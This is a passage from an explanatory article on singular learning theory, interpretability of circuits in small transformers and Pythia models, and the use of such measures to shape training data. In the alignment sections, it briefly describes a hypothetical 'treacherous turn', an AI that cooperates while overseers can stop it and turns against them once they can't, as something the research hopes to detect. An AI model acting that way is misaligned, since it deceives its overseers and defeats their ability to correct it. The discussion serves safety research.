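Ablations also showed that the prediction of some phrases had moved from the first layer to the second. Head 0:0 at first predicted "ago" in phrases like "one year ago". Later, head 1:0 predicted "ago" in these phrases, and 0:0 predicted it only at the end of a word, as in "Santiago".

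Similar tokens don't prove that two heads work together. Nor could the team settle the matter by ablating the first-layer heads, because those heads also do other things. They used a more selective technique called path patching:

1. They ran the model with the first-layer multigram heads ablated and recorded the output of 1:5.
2. They ran the model again with everything intact, except that they replaced the output of 1:5 with the recorded one.
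3. They measured how much the loss increased. Since the rest of the model was undamaged, the increase had to come from what 1:5 no longer received from the first layer.

The test used artificial sentences with parentheses. When the parentheses were nested, path patching increased the loss, starting at about the time the team expected the first-layer heads to change roles. When they weren't nested, path patching increased the loss somewhat during LM4, but very little by the end of LM5. Ablating head 1:5 itself increased the loss sharply.

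It makes sense that nesting is harder, because the model can't just find the last opening bracket. After "(a [b] c", it has to close the round bracket even though the square one opened more recently. The first layer may help 1:5 ignore pairs that are already complete, but the experiment doesn't show what information that layer passes on. Because the experiment ablated all the first-layer multigram heads together, it also doesn't establish that 0:7 in particular supports 1:5.

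The last piece of evidence comes from the weights alone. A K-composition score measures how strongly a second-layer head, in deciding where to attend, reads from the same directions in the model's internal vectors that a first-layer head writes to. For an earlier head with output matrix W_OV and a later head with attention matrix W_QK, it is

‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Between the multigram heads of the two layers, these scores fell during LM2 and rose together in LM4. Meanwhile, the scores between the first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads began to fall. This indicates that the multigram heads became better placed to communicate. Only the path patching shows that they do, and only for 1:5.

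### Would simpler methods have done as well?

In their appendices, Wang and colleagues compare the refined LLC with older measures and say that the LLC "consistently outperforms" those based on the Hessian. The detailed results are less one-sided. The Hessian trace, which adds up the curvature in all directions, showed the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4 but not the one between LM2 and LM3. It partly separated the types of head, although 1:6 could be mistaken for a multigram head. It was too noisy to interpret on code, but it was easier to tune than the LLC. The team also tried to estimate the Hessian's rank, but the result depended on an arbitrary threshold, and they call it inconclusive.

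Ablation was a stronger alternative to the refined LLC. At the end of training, resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text, ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the refined LLC. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a similar but looser agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.64, on bracket matching in a much larger model.

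The LLC curves distinguished 1:6 and the current-token head better than ablation did, but ablation showed more clearly that 0:0 was unusual for much of training, when it spread its attention over the spaces in the text. Ablation ranks the heads of a finished model in much the same order as the LLC and takes less computation. The LLC was more useful for following heads through training, where its curves had clearer peaks and turning points than those of the Hessian trace.

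### Is the circuit as fundamental as the induction circuit?

Hoogland's claim has some support. Multigram heads make up 11 of the 16 heads in this model, and matching nested brackets is a basic case of handling hierarchical structure. Wang and colleagues believe that nobody had previously found a circuit for nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language.

But the evidence is much stronger for the induction circuit than for the multigram circuit. The pairing of previous-token and induction heads also occurs in large language models, as *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) notes, and researchers can describe its algorithm step by step. The causal evidence for the multigram circuit comes from one 3-million-parameter model, because the comparison with three more runs covered the LLC curves and clusters but not the path patching. In a normal transformer, the MLP layers might store many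 of the common phrases, so the attention heads could divide the work differently.

Wang and colleagues also didn't identify the algorithm the heads use, or examine whether it is one of the known methods by which a transformer can match brackets. They don't know what the current-token head does either. Its composition scores with the second-layer multigram heads rise dramatically towards the end of LM4, just as the circuit is forming, and fall again early in LM5, so it may be part of the circuit. If it is, the list of components is incomplete too.

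## Do the methods work in larger models, and do they help with alignment?

Hoogland's reasons for studying a 3-million-parameter model concern much more capable systems. He told Filan that SLT could help researchers know when a model's evaluation results predict its behaviour after deployment. He also hopes that a better-developed theory will "someday" show whether a model is planning a treacherous turn, in which an AI system cooperates while its overseers can still stop it and turns against them once they can't. Timaeus wanted to probe how models generalise to new kinds of data, and eventually to hand its techniques to AI companies and policymakers.

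Most of this depends on understanding generalisation, because deployment brings situations that evaluations didn't cover. A treacherous turn is an extreme case of good behaviour that doesn't carry over to new situations.

### Does SLT explain why neural networks generalise?

In the interview, Hoogland introduced SLT as a theory that answers some questions about "why neural networks are able to generalize as well as they do". Joar Skalse had already argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that SLT doesn't explain this at all.

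A network with 500,000 weights, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, usually recognises new digits well, even though most of the ways it could fit the training images would fail on new ones. Skalse concludes that networks must be biased towards simple functions. SLT might explain this bias, because a Bayesian learner prefers solutions with a low LLC. But the explanation works only if solutions with a low LLC also tend to be simple functions, and Skalse argues that the theory doesn't guarantee this.

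Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights that learns polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

Suppose the only data point is (1, 1). Both the constant f(x) = 1, which is the natural guess, and f(x) = x⁴ fit it. Skalse says that x⁴ has the lower LLC because its weights can move in more directions without changing the function. The learner would then be more likely to learn x⁴, the more complicated answer.

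Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which solution had the lower LLC. In fact, their LLCs are equal. If the loss is the squared error over many inputs, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 to λ, because a squared product such as (θ₂θ₃)² has the same λ as a single squared weight. Both functions therefore have a λ of 5/2, and the multiplicity m, if anything, favours the constant. If the loss covers only the single data point, both have a λ of 1/2.

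Murfet accepted, however, that some model would behave as Skalse described. A simple example is f(x) = a³ + bx. If the data come from f(x) = 1, the loss has ordinary curvature in both weights and λ = 1. If they come from f(x) = x, the best a is zero, where the loss rises only as a⁶, so λ = 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. The sloping line therefore has a lower LLC than the constant, which makes it simpler by that measure.

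Skalse argues more broadly that a learner's biases depend on its prior and on the map from weights to functions, and that SLT abstracts away from both. This isn't quite right, because the LLC does depend on the map, as the cube in the last example shows. But SLT doesn't explain why the map in neural networks should give low LLCs to the functions that people find plausible. Skalse thinks the map probably does, but says that once we assume this, the assumption itself is the explanation and we no longer need SLT.

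Murfet separated the question of how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks, among all such models, do so well on real data. He thought SLT came close to answering the first, subject to several open questions, including whether the limit of infinite data is appropriate and how SGD relates to Bayesian learning. He called the existing results "far from resolving" the second. Skalse answered that this was exactly the criticism.

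Murfet still thought that SLT made progress on the harder question. Watanabe's theory gives the expected loss on new examples as roughly

G ≈ L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is the loss of the solution itself, n is the number of training examples, and ν is a further quantity called the singular fluctuation. If λ + ν is 20 and n is 1,000, the learner pays an extra 0.02. We can then ask why networks trained on natural data end up with low values of L₀, λ and ν. Murfet said that he didn't know much about this. He also said that some people had come away believing SLT had solved the harder problem, and that he saw its value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure.

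Hoogland's sentence in the interview could refer to either question. "Able to generalize" suggests the one Murfet considered nearly settled, but "as well as they do" suggests the one he considered open. If Hoogland meant the open question, he was claiming more than Murfet, his closest collaborator, had claimed a year before. The formula also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. Data in deployment is often different, so the hopes about evaluations and treacherous turns need support from experiments.

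### Compressing models with billions of parameters

The largest models in those experiments belong to Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated LLCs for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, about 2,300 times as many as the model with the multigram circuit. Nobody knows the true LLC of such a model, so the team compared the estimates with an independent measurement of how far they could compress the model before it stopped working properly.

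Their main method was quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. If many settings near the trained one work equally well, coarse rounding has a better chance of landing on a good one. A grid with spacing h divides the space of d weights into cells with a volume of about h^d, while the settings with a loss within ε of the minimum fill a volume of about ε^λ. Requiring a cell to be no larger than this region gives the number of bits needed per weight:

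b ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

At a fixed tolerance, a model with twice the LLC should need twice as many bits. This is only a heuristic, because a cell with a small enough volume may still be the wrong shape to fit in the region.

For each checkpoint, the team found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated LLC (R² = 0.98), though they left some checkpoints out of the fits. Models with higher LLCs were also harder to compress by other methods, such as factorising the weight matrices.

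This is encouraging, since compression doesn't rely on SGLD. But the estimated LLC and the number of values both rose during training, and anything else that grows steadily during training would also correlate with them. λ is defined in the limit of tiny tolerances, and 0.5 is far from that limit, though the team got similar results with other tolerances. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the team describes a straight line for the number of values itself. Urdshals and colleagues say their estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true LLCs.

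### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Compression is a test of one number for a whole model. In November 2026, Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether the geometry shows which components do a particular job. They gave Pythia-1B, which has 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, strings of nested brackets to complete. The multigram circuit does the same kind of task, but they didn't study that circuit.

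To identify the circuit without using any geometry, the team ablated components and restored them one by one until the model had recovered 80 per cent of its preference for the correct closing bracket. They then used path patching and other standard methods to work out what each component did. The circuit has 26 components, 10 of them MLPs, in five stages. Early components encode the tokens and track which brackets are open. Later ones read the type of the most recent open bracket and use it to make a prediction. When the team removed the information about open brackets from the components that write it, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing random information of the same size left accuracy almost unchanged.

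They then measured the landscape around all 144 components at 154 checkpoints. They defined the loss as the gap between the altered model's predictions and the original ones. This gap is zero at the original weights, so every checkpoint is at a minimum by construction, which removes one of the theoretical problems with earlier LLC estimates. Their simplest measure was the Fisher trace, which adds up the curvature of this loss in every direction. They also counted the directions that the loss constrains, which is closer to what the LLC is meant to capture. They then checked whether each measure agreed with the effect of ablating the component.

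| Geometric measure | What the team compared | Rank correlation with ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | Changes between neighbouring checkpoints | 0.51 |
| Fisher trace | The same, but with the median component's ablation effects | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | Changes, for the 118 components outside the circuit | 0.47 |
| Count of constrained directions | Changes, for the 26 circuit components | 0.09 |
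| LLC estimate | All components at the final checkpoint, artificial strings | 0.64 |
| LLC estimate | All components at the final checkpoint, brackets in natural text | 0.16 |

A component's Fisher trace correlates with its own ablation effects at 0.51, but it correlates almost as well with those of the median component (the row below). Most of the agreement therefore comes from a trend across the whole model, which doesn't help identify the component that is changing.

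The 0.09 is more worrying for SLT. Ji and colleagues explain that the circuit components became more important by growing stronger in directions that the loss already constrained. This makes the loss steeper in those directions without constraining new ones, and the LLC by definition doesn't depend on steepness. So a measure close to the LLC can miss the growth of a circuit that has already formed, even though developmental interpretability is supposed to track such growth.

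At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimate agreed fairly well with ablation on artificial strings. However, it also ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997, so at these settings it contained hardly any information beyond curvature. On natural text, the agreement with ablation nearly disappeared, and the correlation among attention heads alone was slightly negative. The natural text had only 177 closing brackets to score, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and the team hadn't identified the circuit there. When they changed how far the sampler moved different weights, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. The estimates evidently depend on such choices, although the true LLC doesn't.

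These LLC estimates came from a Metropolis sampler, which can reject a proposed step. The team had found that plain SGLD moved the weights much too far. With the standard localisation strength of 100, it displaced them by about three or seven times their typical size, depending on the step size. None of the 48 runs at the standard settings left the model's predictions intact. In at least 21 of 24 cases the estimate was negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. Holding the weights close enough would take a localisation strength of about 700,000, but the localisation term would then overwhelm the loss, and the samples would contain almost no information about the loss landscape. The team concluded that no choice of localisation term would fix this and that researchers have to restrict the samples directly.

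This casts doubt on LLC estimates from plain SGLD at this scale. It doesn't directly undermine the compression results, because Urdshals and colleagues used a variant that adapts the step size to each weight. Plain SGLD still seems to measure something real about the network, but something other than the LLC as SLT defines it. In a separate set of runs, also with large displacements, its output partly followed how well the model had learned to represent the distance to the last open bracket, which none of the local measures did.

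### Using the theory to choose training data

When Hoogland told Filan that work on changing the data was only starting, he probably had in mind what became susceptibilities. Baker and colleagues define them by imagining that a small fraction h of other data, such as computer code, enters the training distribution. The loss landscape then shifts slightly. Let φ be the rise in loss when only one head's weights vary, and let ⟨φ⟩ be its average over the settings that the posterior favours. The head's susceptibility to the new data is

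χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

Researchers can estimate this derivative without retraining the model, because it equals −Cov(φ, ΔL), where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. They can sample weight settings around the existing model once and compute the covariance for as many datasets as they like, or even for single tokens. Relative to the head's average, a negative value for a token means changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make that token less likely, which suggests that the head helps predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses it.

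Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, turn the calculation around. If a matrix χ gives the effect of each change in the data on each measurement of the model, one can solve for the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired effect:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here dμ is the desired change in the measurements and χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, which replaces 1/χ when the matrix has no exact inverse.

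Wang and Murfet tried this on the same small transformer in which Hoogland and colleagues had found stages. One pattern in its susceptibilities linked the induction circuit to tokens that continue a sequence from earlier in the text. They retrained the model with different weights on these tokens, using four random seeds for each weighting. When the weight was zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When it was doubled or quadrupled, the heads formed earlier and more strongly, and the models with quadrupled weight often had three induction heads instead of the usual one. Someone who already understood induction heads could have chosen similar tokens by hand, so the experiment is mainly a check that the method works.

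Their other experiment is more relevant to alignment. Small transformers learned to classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order, such as "))((". A model could get a perfect score on this data either by checking the nesting or by just checking that the numbers were equal. Only testing it on the omitted strings would show which rule it had learned. Most models trained on the original data learned to count.

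Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so in the free energy formula the LLC determines which one is favored. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise one rule's LLC more than the other's. They generated more examples of two kinds and trained 100 new models on each modified dataset.

- Adding strings that were nested except for an extra pair of closing parentheses raised the LLC of the nesting solution, as they had predicted. All 100 new models learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted strings fell from 0.310 to 0.004.
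- Adding strings with nearly equal counts raised average accuracy to 0.497, so more models learned to check the nesting. The team had expected these strings to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, the LLC fell for both solutions, and it fell further for nesting.

The difference between the LLCs shifted in the intended direction both times, and the models changed accordingly. This is stronger evidence than seeing the LLC and a model's structure change together during training, because the researchers intervened and predicted the direction of the result. It doesn't prove that the LLC was the cause, since the added strings could have affected training in other ways. The unexpected fall in the LLC also shows that the method can be wrong about how an intervention works. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a calculation based on infinitesimal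 changes.

The task is a small version of a real safety problem, in which two models look identical on all the available tests but behave differently elsewhere. However, the researchers already had 30 trained models that included examples of both solutions, and could measure which examples were hard for each. A company worried about a treacherous turn wouldn't have a known treacherous model for comparison, and couldn't train dozens of copies of its largest model to look for one.

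### From Timaeus to Resolution

None of these studies shows any of the uses Hoogland listed working in a frontier model. The largest applications Ji and colleagues mention are to the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. Resolution, the new employer of Hoogland and Murfet, writes in its founding announcement that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale.

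Its founders want to change this by growing to between 40 and 80 full-time staff within two years, raising an initial $100–150 million, and automating much of their research. SLT is now one of several approaches they use. They think it might identify when and where to intervene in training, but not how. For that they look to scalable oversight, which develops ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check.

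The founders describe their research as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", and say they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed. They hope pursuing many at once will improve the odds, but they aren't confident that automated research will work in time.
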